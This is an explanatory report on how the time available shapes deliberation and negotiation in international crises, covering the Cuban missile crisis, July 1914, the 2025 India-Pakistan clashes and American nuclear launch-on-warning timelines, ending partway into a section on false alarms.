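# Human control and negotiation in crises that last days, minutes or seconds

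## What sets the time available in a crisis

An international crisis is a confrontation in which the leaders of at least one state see a danger to something they value, expect that fighting may follow, and know they cannot delay a response indefinitely. Some crises last months, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute. The time available limits both deliberation, which is weighing options and evidence within one side before acting, and negotiation, which is exchanging offers, threats or explanations with the other side before acting. Negotiation usually takes longer because the other side also has to read the message and decide what to do. When there is no time for either, governments have to decide in advance what their people or machines will do.

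### What counts as a crisis

Political scientists have argued for decades about how short the time to respond must be for a situation to count as a crisis. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond, and surprises them. On this definition, time runs out when events have changed the choice itself. In June 1950 the South Korean army was collapsing, and American leaders thought North Korea would soon hold the whole peninsula. President Truman first met his advisers on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early the following Friday. Hermann put that decision near the short end of the scale of decision time, but not at the very end, because a missile attack already in flight would leave less time.

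Michael Brecher of McGill University disagreed with parts of this in a 1979 article that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*. Brecher's version became the basis of the International Crisis Behavior Project, the main academic database of crises. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) sets three conditions for a crisis: a state's highest-level decision-makers must perceive a threat to basic values, finite time to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities.

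Brecher and Wilkenfeld leave out Hermann's condition of surprise, require "finite" rather than short time, and add the likelihood of fighting. Brecher based these changes on two cases, the Berlin crisis of 1961, which lasted three months, and the crisis before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, which lasted three weeks. Neither surprised American or Israeli leaders, and in 1967 the Israelis were willing to wait another week or two. They felt pressure because they knew they would have to choose for or against war at some point, even if the date was vague. Hermann had also found in his early simulations that threat and decision time were correlated with each other but not with surprise. By 1980 he no longer treated surprise as a necessary condition (*Crises in World Politics*, 1982).

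Using the broader definition, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. It would list far fewer if each had to be both sudden and brief.

Surprise still matters when time is short, because people who expect an event can do some of their thinking beforehand. Hermann used the term "reflexive" for high-threat, short-time situations that leaders had anticipated, and expected decisions in them to be faster than in a true crisis. The Berlin blockade of 1948 is an example. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, had proposed an airlift by early April. When the Soviet Union began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for flights to start the next day. But deciding this quickly leaves leaders no time to consider major alternatives to their existing plan. *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (Hermann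 and Dayton, 2014) examined 81 cases and also found that perceived urgency and surprise helped to shape how policymakers decided. Surprise therefore seems more useful as something to measure in each crisis than as a condition for calling an event a crisis.

### The time budget

The time pressure on leaders in a crisis depends on how long they need as well as how long they have. Brecher distinguished "crisis time" from "clock time" on this basis. Leaders who have 48 hours will hardly be affected by time if they can resolve the problem in 24, but it will affect their behavior a great deal if they need 96. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, cites a similar idea from the political scientist John Oneal, who divided the time available by the time needed and treated a smaller ratio as a more severe crisis. Brecher's two cases give ratios of 2 and 0.5.

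For an attack, one can break the time needed into parts. Warning time is the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival. Most of it may be gone before anybody chooses anything. Sensors have to pick the object out from the background (detection), someone or something has to work out what it is (identification), the report has to reach a person with authority and the order has to come back (communication), and the response has to take effect (action). Decision time is the remainder:

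decision time = warning time − (detection + identification + communication + action)

Suppose a crew has 90 seconds of warning. Detection takes 10 seconds, identification 20, communication 10, and the defending missile needs 20 seconds to reach its target. These steps take 60 seconds in total, which leaves 30 for the decision.

Action time differs between responses, so each option has its own deadline for choosing it. In the example, an interceptor that needs 20 seconds of flight leaves 30 seconds to decide, while one that needs 45 seconds leaves five. An option whose fixed steps take longer than the warning time can be used only if someone chose it before the attack began. The same limits apply in longer crises, since a blockade takes days to set up and an army may take weeks to mobilise.

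A second sum tests whether the two sides can negotiate:

possible rounds = decision time ÷ time for one exchange of messages

The number of exchanges two governments can complete is the warning time divided by the time one exchange takes, rounded down because an unfinished exchange doesn't settle anything. One exchange includes drafting, translating and sending a message, then waiting while the other government reads it, argues about it and replies. The following figures are invented, and the ultimatum example uses the time until the deadline as the warning time.

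| Situation | Time until attack or deadline | Already committed | Decision time | One exchange | Possible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew facing an incoming missile | 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 0 |
| Leader told of a distant launch | 25 minutes | 18 minutes | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 |
| Government facing an ultimatum | 72 hours | 12 hours | 60 hours | 6 hours | 10 |

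In the middle row, seven minutes is enough for a leader to question an adviser and ask whether the warning could be false, but not enough for a single exchange with the other side. A direct link that cut the exchange to three minutes would allow two rounds. No communications link would help the crew in the first row much, because even with a perfect line to the enemy commander, two people would have 30 seconds to identify the missile, agree what had happened and stop it.

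The result is also an upper limit on the time for negotiation. The people deciding need some of those minutes for their own discussion, and they may have nobody on the other side to talk to, or no reason to believe the reply.

### Where deadlines come from

Physics sets some deadlines. A missile that travels one kilometre a second, and that radar first detects 90 kilometres away, arrives 90 seconds later. Better sensors can detect it earlier and better organisation can waste less of the available time, but once the missile is in flight the defenders cannot delay its arrival.

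Opponents also set deadlines, which they can move. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin. The deadline passed in May 1959 without the action he had threatened. An opponent can create a deadline without announcing it, as when Soviet crews worked in 1962 to make missiles in Cuba ready to fire. In both cases someone on the other side can grant more time, so the two sides can bargain over the deadline itself.

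The deadlines that are hardest to see from outside are those that leaders impose on themselves through their plans and fears. Paul collects cases of governments that believed they had to fight soon or lose the chance. In July 1941 Admiral Nagano, the Japanese navy chief, told a conference that Japan could still defeat the United States but that its chances would shrink as American defences grew. Before the 1991 Gulf War General Colin Powell, the top American military officer, argued for containing Iraq by economic and military pressure, and President George H. W. Bush reportedly replied, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy." Bush's deadline came from his expectation that support at home and among allies would fade, not from an Iraqi ultimatum or an incoming missile.

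Paul calls this slower kind of pressure "intermediate", says it can last up to about three years, and distinguishes it from the "immediate" pressure at the height of a crisis. Paul argues that shifts in military strength, alliances or war plans lead to war mainly when leaders also feel that time is running out. The cases illustrate this argument more than they prove it, because Paul takes most of them from wars that did happen, and leaders who have decided to fight have a strong motive to say they could not wait. In a few cases, leaders did not go to war. During the 1962 war between China and India, Pakistan's president had an opportunity to attack in Kashmir but held back after President Kennedy strongly opposed it. A self-imposed deadline depends on a forecast, so a change in the forecast or in the consequences of acting on it can remove the deadline.

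### Why an advantage in striking first makes both sides hurry

Fear of being struck first can set a deadline even when both governments want peace. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account. A householder goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up in this position, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" as each side's fear fed the other's.

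Weapons that can destroy most of an enemy's forces on the ground give a country more reason to strike first, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Without such weapons, the country loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if it is struck first, and 80 if it strikes first, because the victim will still hit back hard. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so striking first is the better choice only if *p* is above 80%. If both sides have such weapons, the loss from striking first falls to 20 and the threshold drops to 20%. A government that thinks there is a 25% chance of attack then has a reason to start the war.

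The other government can do the same calculation, and each knows that the other is doing it. If one side orders an alert as a precaution, the other raises its estimate of *p* and orders its own alert, which raises the first side's estimate. Delay also becomes dangerous, because the opponent might strike first during any hour spent checking a report or waiting for a reply. The deadline then comes from the gap between 20 and 100. Cold War strategists tried to close that gap by putting missiles in underground silos and on submarines, where enough of them would survive an attack that striking first would bring nearly the same losses as waiting.

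In his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the argument to the start of the First World War. The blog Isegoria reproduces the passage in *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it…* (2026). European armies in 1914 relied on railways and reservists, and mobilisation, once begun, was hard and dangerous to stop. A country's preparations for war also looked to its neighbours like steps towards starting one. During the July crisis the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, complained that every hour of delay made things worse because Russia gained by it.

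It is less clear how far mutual alarm explains that war. Paul also quotes Moltke telling a conference in December 1912, well before the crisis, that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better for Germany". Moltke already wanted war, so he is a poor example of time pressure driving a peaceful government into it. Mutual alarm probably had the most effect on leaders who were still undecided, because it took away the days in which they might have talked.

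### The decision cycle and the person in it

Military writers often describe the use of time in combat with a cycle set out by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients by fitting what he sees to his training and expectations, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. The action changes the situation and the cycle starts again. The cycle matches the time budget fairly closely. Detection is part of observing, identification is part of orienting, and communication takes up time between the steps.

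Boyd argued that the side that gets through the cycle faster has an advantage because it acts again while its opponent is still responding to the previous move, so the opponent's picture of events is always out of date. This approach suits a dogfight but can be harmful in a crisis. A government that wants its opponent to accept an offer needs the opponent to observe the offer, understand it and decide, and pressure that disrupts this process also disrupts the opponent's ability to accept.

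Automation speeds up the cycle by handing some of its steps to machines. Three standard terms describe where that leaves the person:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon fires within limits set beforehand and nobody can step in.

Having a human in the loop differs most from having one on the loop when the person does nothing. If the operator in the crew with 30 seconds of decision time is unsure and lets all 30 pass, a system with a human in the loop launches no interceptor, and an incoming missile may hit. With a human on the loop, the interceptor launches, and if the object was an airliner, its passengers may die. Choosing between the two arrangements therefore partly means choosing which mistake hesitation will produce. With a human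 out of the loop, the people who set the system's limits decided hours or months earlier, with time to think but without knowing what would appear on the radar.

All of these time limits can apply in one crisis. In 1914 German generals were counting in years, because they expected Russia to have increased its military power by 40% by 1917. They were also counting in weeks, because they had based their war plan on Russia needing more than six to mobilise. By the end of July Moltke was counting in hours. In a modern crisis, some decisions may also have to be made in seconds. Two governments may have three days to bargain, enough for a dozen exchanges, while their warships and aircraft operate close together and any crew that sees an unidentified object approaching has half a minute to respond. If that crew fires, the governments may lose their remaining time to bargain.

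## Crises that last days: how time is used to deliberate and negotiate

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. American leaders spent the first six days deliberating in secret and the next six negotiating. Many of their recordings, minutes and letters survive, so historians can follow how they used the time almost hour by hour.

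### Six days of secret deliberation

President John F. Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October that a U-2 spy plane had photographed missile sites in Cuba. He met his advisers at 11:45, and by the end of the meeting he expected to bomb the sites. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, according to the JFK Library's transcript, meaning an air strike on the missiles alone. He had not decided whether to bomb the airfields as well, or to invade. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said the air force could be ready within days, or within hours if necessary.

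Kennedy's advisers thought they had little time. McNamara wanted any strike to come before the missiles were operational, because a missile that survived the bombing might then be fired at the American east coast. They also expected the secret to get out. McNamara guessed that Congress would know within a week, and Kennedy thought he had two or three days. Warning the Soviet Union first would have opened negotiations, but Kennedy objected that if he announced a strike four days ahead, the Soviets could announce on the third day that the missiles had warheads and that they would fire them if attacked.

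The air strike was still the leading option on the evening of 17 October, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Opinion began to move towards a blockade the next morning, partly because the advisers expected allies to react badly to an attack. The same day, the CIA reported that some of the mobile missiles were already operational. This weakened the case for the strike McNamara had described two days earlier, when he said he would argue strongly against attacking a launcher that could fire a warhead.

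The proposed air strike also grew over the extra days. On the first day Kennedy could still consider striking only three missile bases. McNamara later reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought this impractical, and their plan expanded to 500 sorties against missiles, airfields, ports and guns. On 19 October the advisers split into two groups, one for the blockade and one for the strike. Each group wrote out its full plan, gave it to the other to criticise, and then revised it.

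Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. The minutes in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) show that he knew more missiles would become operational while it was in force. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that the chiefs preferred to bomb on Tuesday 23 October, when their forces would be ready. Kennedy ordered preparations for a strike to continue in case he needed one.

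This deliberation hindered negotiation. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House for an appointment made before the discovery, and told Kennedy that Soviet arms in Cuba were defensive. Kennedy had the photographs but did not mention them, because he had not yet settled on a response and feared that revealing what he knew would give the Soviets the initiative.

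### Would a 24-hour deadline have led to an air strike?

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, thought these days had been essential. In his posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), he wrote that if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, its choice would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks".

The recordings support the first half of this. A decision on 17 October would probably, though not certainly, have been for an air strike. At the end of the first meeting McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether the president had ruled out a political approach, and someone, probably Taylor, answered that they would develop both. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* adds that the State Department went away to study how to act against the missiles without surprising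 allies.

Nobody can know whether the risks would have been far greater, because that depends on how the Soviet Union would have responded to bombing. One piece of evidence for Robert Kennedy's view emerged long after he died. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Sergey Radchenko writes that on 22 October Moscow explicitly prohibited its forces in Cuba from using any of their nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander had authority to use the short-range ones before that date. Radchenko thinks he probably did not, but an American attack on 17 or 18 October would have hit Soviet troops before they received that order.

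Robert Kennedy is a less reliable witness to his own part in the debate. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic picture of him in the literature to his own memoir, in which he says he supported the blockade. But when an adviser speculated on 18 October that a blockade might bring down Fidel Castro, he replied, "Has a blockade ever brought anybody down?" The next day, as the History News Network recounts, he said it would be better for the country's children and grandchildren to eliminate the Soviet threat now. The memoir also places Gromyko's visit on Wednesday, but the official record places it on Thursday. Still, his claim about the 24 hours rests mostly on the group's first reaction, which the tapes independently confirm.

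The Joint Chiefs had the same six days as Kennedy but did not change their minds. They wanted to bomb at the end of the six days and still wanted to a week later. A report from the United States Institute of Peace argues that the outcome could have been very different under another president. The six days probably mattered mainly because Kennedy was willing to drop his first idea.

### Six days of slow messages

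At 6 p.m. on 22 October American officials delivered a letter to the Soviet government, and an hour later Kennedy announced the blockade on television. He called it a "quarantine" for legal reasons. It took effect on 24 October, which gave Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, more than a day to decide what his ships should do before any of them met the US Navy. By the afternoon of the 24th, his ships had begun to turn back. An air strike would not have given him that time, and he would have had to choose a response after Soviet soldiers had died.

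Kennedy sent Khrushchev four letters between 22 and 27 October, and Khrushchev had answered all of them by 28 October, a rate of about one exchange every day and a half. Transmission took up much of this time. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. According to the State Department's note in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later. The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time, so translating and preparing the letter took a little over two hours, and sending, decoding and passing it on took about nine.

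The Americans also had to interpret the letter, because Khrushchev did not say outright that he would remove the missiles. He offered to declare that Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade, and wrote that Soviet military specialists would then no longer be needed there. A Soviet intelligence officer, Alexandr Fomin, had hinted at clearer terms to an American television reporter, John Scali. Under those terms, the missiles would be dismantled in return for a public promise not to invade.

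Before Kennedy's advisers had discussed this offer, a second one arrived. News of it reached them as their Saturday morning meeting began, according to History News Network's *October 27, 1962*. Khrushchev had broadcast it on Moscow radio, and he now also wanted the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. The broadcast avoided the half-day delay but made the demand public. NATO would see Kennedy trading away an ally's defences under threat if he accepted, and everyone would know if Khrushchev later dropped the demand.

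The annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that the advisers were unsure which of the two letters was the real offer. After hours of argument, Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel, Ted Sorensen, left the room and took 45 minutes to draft an answer to the first letter. It accepted the terms Khrushchev had roughly proposed on Friday, made more specific by what Fomin had told Scali, and did not address the demand about Turkey. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962) left Washington at 8:05 p.m. The president's staff also gave the text to the Soviet embassy and the press so that Moscow would not have to wait for the telegram.

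The United States could not mention the missiles in Turkey in a public letter, so Robert Kennedy discussed them in person with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at 7:45 that evening. McNamara had said on 19 October that the United States would probably have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy to negotiate the removal of those in Cuba. Some of the president's advisers therefore had eight days to get used to the idea before Robert Kennedy made the offer.

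The two men left different accounts of the conversation. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), written that night, Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy saw no "unsurmountable difficulties" over Turkey, needed four or five months to remove the missiles, and insisted on secrecy. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy says he told Dobrynin there could be no quid pro quo, but that the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis. He crossed out the passage about the timetable in his own report to the secretary of state. The cable is probably closer to what Moscow understood, because Dobrynin had no obvious reason to invent an offer he was passing to his superiors, and Robert Kennedy had a political reason to play it down.

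Dobrynin's and Robert Kennedy's accounts also differ on the deadline. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy asked for a reply the next day and called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". In his memoir, Kennedy says he told Dobrynin that only a few hours remained and that the United States would remove the bases if the Soviet Union did not. Either way, Khrushchev knew roughly when an answer would be too late, and he could accept without appearing to give in to a formal ultimatum.

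Khrushchev accepted on the morning of Sunday 28 October, again by radio. President Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered the broadcast without waiting for the official text. By using public channels, the two leaders completed an exchange in little more time than Friday's letter had taken to travel one way. The following year their governments set up a direct hotline. The two sides bargained over inspections and Soviet bombers for another three weeks. Because the immediate danger had passed, Kennedy could agree to put off the question of the bombers until the missiles were out. He lifted the quarantine on 20 November.

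### Fast decisions inside the slow crisis

While the two governments exchanged letters, their subordinates were making much quicker decisions. On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow.

When the news reached the White House, Kennedy's advisers almost all agreed at first that American aircraft should destroy the anti-aircraft sites early the next morning. Kennedy wanted proof that the plane had not simply crashed, and he asked what the Soviet Union might do in Turkey or Berlin if he attacked. He resisted pressure for immediate action, according to the JFK Library's account of the day, and put off the attack for at least a day, long enough for Khrushchev's answer to arrive. But American reconnaissance flights would continue, and Robert Kennedy told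 Dobrynin that if anyone fired at them again, the Americans would fire back. How much time the leaders had left therefore depended partly on whether gun and missile crews in Cuba fired at the next plane.

On the same day, American destroyers were pursuing B-59, a Soviet submarine armed with one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. The destroyers were dropping practice depth charges, which are loud but carry little explosive, as a signal to surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not easily find out whether a war had started.

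There are several versions of what happened next. The best known comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" He then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

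Other accounts place the danger after the submarine had surfaced. In a 1997 talk published by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov described aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinding the captain with searchlights and firing more than 300 shells. He said the captain could have dived on instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. He mentioned a nuclear weapon only when quoting a headline and did not describe his own role. In 2012 Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said that Savitsky had ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the hatch. According to Ketov, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

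The historian Serhii Plokhy combines these accounts in *Nuclear Folly*. As The American Scholar summarises it, Arkhipov dissuaded the captain once before the submarine surfaced, and the blocked hatch delayed the captain a second time, long enough for both men to see an apology flashed from the destroyer USS *Cony*. Radchenko is much more sceptical. He calls the story "contradictory oral history" and agrees with a colleague who judged the chance of nuclear war from it to be "exceedingly small". The submarine commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention the incident, but the omission is weak evidence either way, because the commanders tried to keep the incident secret for almost 40 years. Savranskaya (2005), by contrast with Radchenko, concludes from interviews and documents in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that officers contemplated using tactical nuclear weapons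 more than once.

Ketov was not aboard B-59, and Orlov did not see the exchange on the conning tower, so it is hard to be sure who stopped whom. The accounts agree that the Americans' signals could look like an attack. Savitsky had perhaps a few minutes to work out whether they were signals or an attack, and no letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could have reached him in time.

### July 1914: weeks available, hours used

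European governments had more time in 1914 than Kennedy had in 1962. Thirty-seven days passed between the assassination of the Austrian heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June and Britain's entry into the war on 4 August. Austria-Hungary spent the first 25 days securing German support, arguing internally and drafting demands on Serbia, whose officials it blamed for the murder. It held the demands back until the French president had left Russia, so that French and Russian leaders could not plan a response face to face.

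Austria-Hungary finally delivered its ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to respond. Like Kennedy, the Austrians had deliberated in secret before making a public demand. But Kennedy set no fixed deadline for his first demand, and he began with an action that took days to develop. The Austrian leaders mostly wanted a war with Serbia and expected it to reject the ultimatum. Russia asked them to extend the deadline, and they refused.

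Serbia replied a few minutes before the deadline. It accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austrian officials take part in an investigation on Serbian soil. The Austrian envoy broke off relations and left Belgrade within the hour. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany did not read the reply until three days later, on the morning of 28 July. He decided that it removed every reason for war and suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. Austria declared war on Serbia that same day, before his change of mind could affect anything.

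Mobilisation timetables then took up most of the remaining time. On the evening of 29 July Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilisation of the Russian army after a telegram from the Kaiser. His ministers and generals persuaded him to restore it the next afternoon, arguing that a partial mobilisation against Austria alone would disrupt a full one if Germany joined in. Germany responded by giving Russia 12 hours to stop. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that Britain and France might stay out, and he wanted to send his whole army east. The general staff had prepared only one plan, which began in the west, and its chief told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

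The political scientist Ole Holsti studied how leaders experienced this shrinking time during the 1914 crisis. In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) and earlier articles, he coded their messages and memoranda, and recorded how often they mentioned time pressure and whether they described a course of action as a choice or a necessity. Leaders mentioned time more often as war approached. They also increasingly wrote as though their own side had no alternatives while their opponents were still free to stop. The number of messages rose as well, so officials had more to read and less time to read it.

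If each government thinks that only the other one can stop, both will wait for a concession that neither believes it can make. This fits the last week of July 1914 well. Time pressure may not have caused the belief, because some of these leaders, like those in Paul's cases, may have been justifying a war they had already chosen. Holsti also compared 1914 with October 1962 and found that the leaders in 1962 worried about being rushed and tried to slow events down. Two crises are too few to establish how much of the difference came from time, from the people involved, or from everyone in 1962 knowing what nuclear weapons would do.

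The International Crisis Behavior dataset records the length and violence of hundreds of crises, but comparing the two does not easily settle the matter either, because length is partly a result of violence. A crisis that turns into a war may go on for months because of the fighting, while one that ends with a quick concession will look short and peaceful. The dataset also records a better measure, the time from the event that triggers a crisis to a state's first major response, which was six days for the United States in 1962. But a short response time could mean either that a government had no time or that it had plenty and chose to act at once.

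### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, went through a much faster version of this in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended a treaty on sharing river water the next day, but waited until 15 days after the attack to use force.

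In the early hours of 7 May, Indian forces struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that India described as terrorist camps. The strikes took less than half an hour. The Indian government immediately called them "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had not hit any Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some aircraft, without giving a number. Over the next two days the two sides shelled each other across the line that divides Kashmir and sent large numbers of drones over the border.

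On 10 May India attacked Pakistani air bases, including one beside Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. Pakistan launched its own operation against Indian bases. At 3:35 p.m. Indian time, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart. They agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m., which left them 85 minutes to get the order to every unit. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the officers spoke again on 12 May.

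The two officers had a fast line of communication throughout the four days. According to the Indian director general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India tried to use it after the first strikes to explain what it had done, but Pakistan turned the approach down and said that a severe response was inevitable. If his account is right, the line had little effect until both sides were ready to stop. Pakistan probably did not want to end the exchange before it had visibly hit back.

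India and Pakistan still disagree about who arranged the ceasefire. President Donald Trump announced it on social media before either government did, said the United States had mediated, and later claimed he had used trade as leverage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President JD Vance had spent 48 hours talking to senior figures on both sides. Pakistan thanked Trump. India insists that the two militaries settled it directly, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump so in June, according to India's foreign secretary. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan has long wanted it, so each had a reason to give the account it did. The accounts are partly compatible, because American officials could have pressed Pakistan to make the call even if two officers reached the agreement by telephone.

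The 2025 crisis left much less room for error than the one in 1962. Kennedy took six days to choose his first move, and nobody died in combat until the twelfth day. India's first move in 2025 was an attack with missiles and bombs, and after that each side had only hours to judge whether the latest attack was another limited one or the start of something larger.

### Why deadlines also produce agreements

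In these cases a deadline mostly appears as a danger, but without one people may have little reason to settle. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker tested this in the laboratory in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Pairs of anonymous players bargained through computers over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, which could differ between the two players. They had several minutes to agree, and if they failed, neither got anything.

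Unequal prizes gave the players a reason to disagree about how to divide the tickets. Suppose one could win $20 and the other $5. An even split gives both the same chance of winning, but the first player can expect $10 on average and the second only $2.50. If the first player gets 20% of the tickets and the second gets 80%, each can expect $4. Both divisions seem fair in some way, so each player can argue for the one that favors them.

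A large share of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, many of them in the last five, and some pairs ran out of time and got nothing. When the experimenters varied the prizes and what the players knew about them, the terms of the agreements changed considerably, but their timing changed little. This is probably because waiting carried almost no risk until the end. A player who conceded early gave up tickets that the other might have conceded first, whereas holding out in the final seconds put everything at risk.

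Something similar may have happened on the last weekend of October 1962. Kennedy's advisers had been discussing the missiles in Turkey for more than a week, but he offered to remove them only when he expected fighting within days, and Khrushchev accepted the next morning. The comparison is limited because the students in the laboratory risked losing only a small prize, all saw the same clock, and could send an offer and get an answer in seconds. A government whose messages take eleven hours to arrive cannot wait as long as the students did, because an offer sent less than eleven hours before the deadline would arrive after the war had begun.

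## Decisions in minutes: nuclear warning and the order to launch

In 1962, a letter between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive. A nuclear missile fired from the other side of the planet reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast takes about 15. Governments that want to be able to respond before the incoming missiles land plan for launch on warning, which means firing their own nuclear missiles on a report of an attack. They plan this so that they can use missiles in fixed silos before the attack destroys them. But nobody can recall a missile in flight, so a leader who acts on a false report starts a nuclear war.

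### From the first signal to the launch

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives times for most steps of the American launch procedure. Bruce Blair knew the system well as a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command at Princeton, but he also campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons.

Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, usually within about a minute of launch. Warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to judge whether North America is under attack. If it seems to be, officers set up an emergency conference between the president and senior advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options. In some situations this briefing may last only 30 seconds, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide.

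The president picks an option and reads out a code to prove his identity, which takes a few seconds. The Pentagon's war room needs a couple of minutes to prepare and send an order shorter than a tweet. Crews in the underground launch centres can finish their checklist in a little over a minute. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision, while submarines need about 15 minutes to launch theirs.

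These figures fit into the time budget from the start of the report. The minute for detection is an assumption, and the other figures are Blair's.

| Step | Missile from land | Missile from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Assessment | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching from silos | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
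| Left for the conference, the briefing and the decision | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |

A president who knew that only land-based missiles were coming would have time for a short discussion. But a large attack would probably include submarines, whose missiles could destroy Washington and the communications needed to send the launch order before the land-based missiles arrived. The president would therefore have to plan for the six minutes in the second column. If it took two minutes to get everyone on the line and 30 seconds to brief them, three and a half minutes would remain for the decision.

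Some advisers may not join the emergency conference at all. According to Blair, when officials called these conferences during exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and other countries, key advisers often did not get word in time. Sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call. The president can order a launch without anyone's consent, and the defense secretary does not have to confirm the order. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, a study of nuclear command, control and communications, finds that a single leader holds this authority in almost every nuclear-armed state.

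The procedure also pushes the president towards launching. General Lee Butler, a former head of the American strategic forces, said that official policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the military had never accepted this in its operations. Officers called the resulting pressure "jamming" the president. A White House official said in 1997 that the United States did not rely on launch on warning and would confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. President Obama later told the Pentagon to further reduce its reliance on launch on warning, but Blair reported that exercises still included jamming.

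Strategic Command has tried to gain time by starting the procedure earlier, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. This gives the president more time to decide, but with weaker evidence, because a missile on a launch pad could be there for a test. As a result, presidents have received several alerts about threats that were still ambiguous.

Russia also keeps the ability to launch on warning, and China seems to be acquiring it. The Pentagon's 2024 and 2025 reports on Chinese military power described a shift toward launch on warning, although most of China's strategic forces had not made that shift as of 2023.

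### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a simulated attack onto a computer connected to the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, although the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected any missiles. They took about six minutes to establish that the attack was not real.

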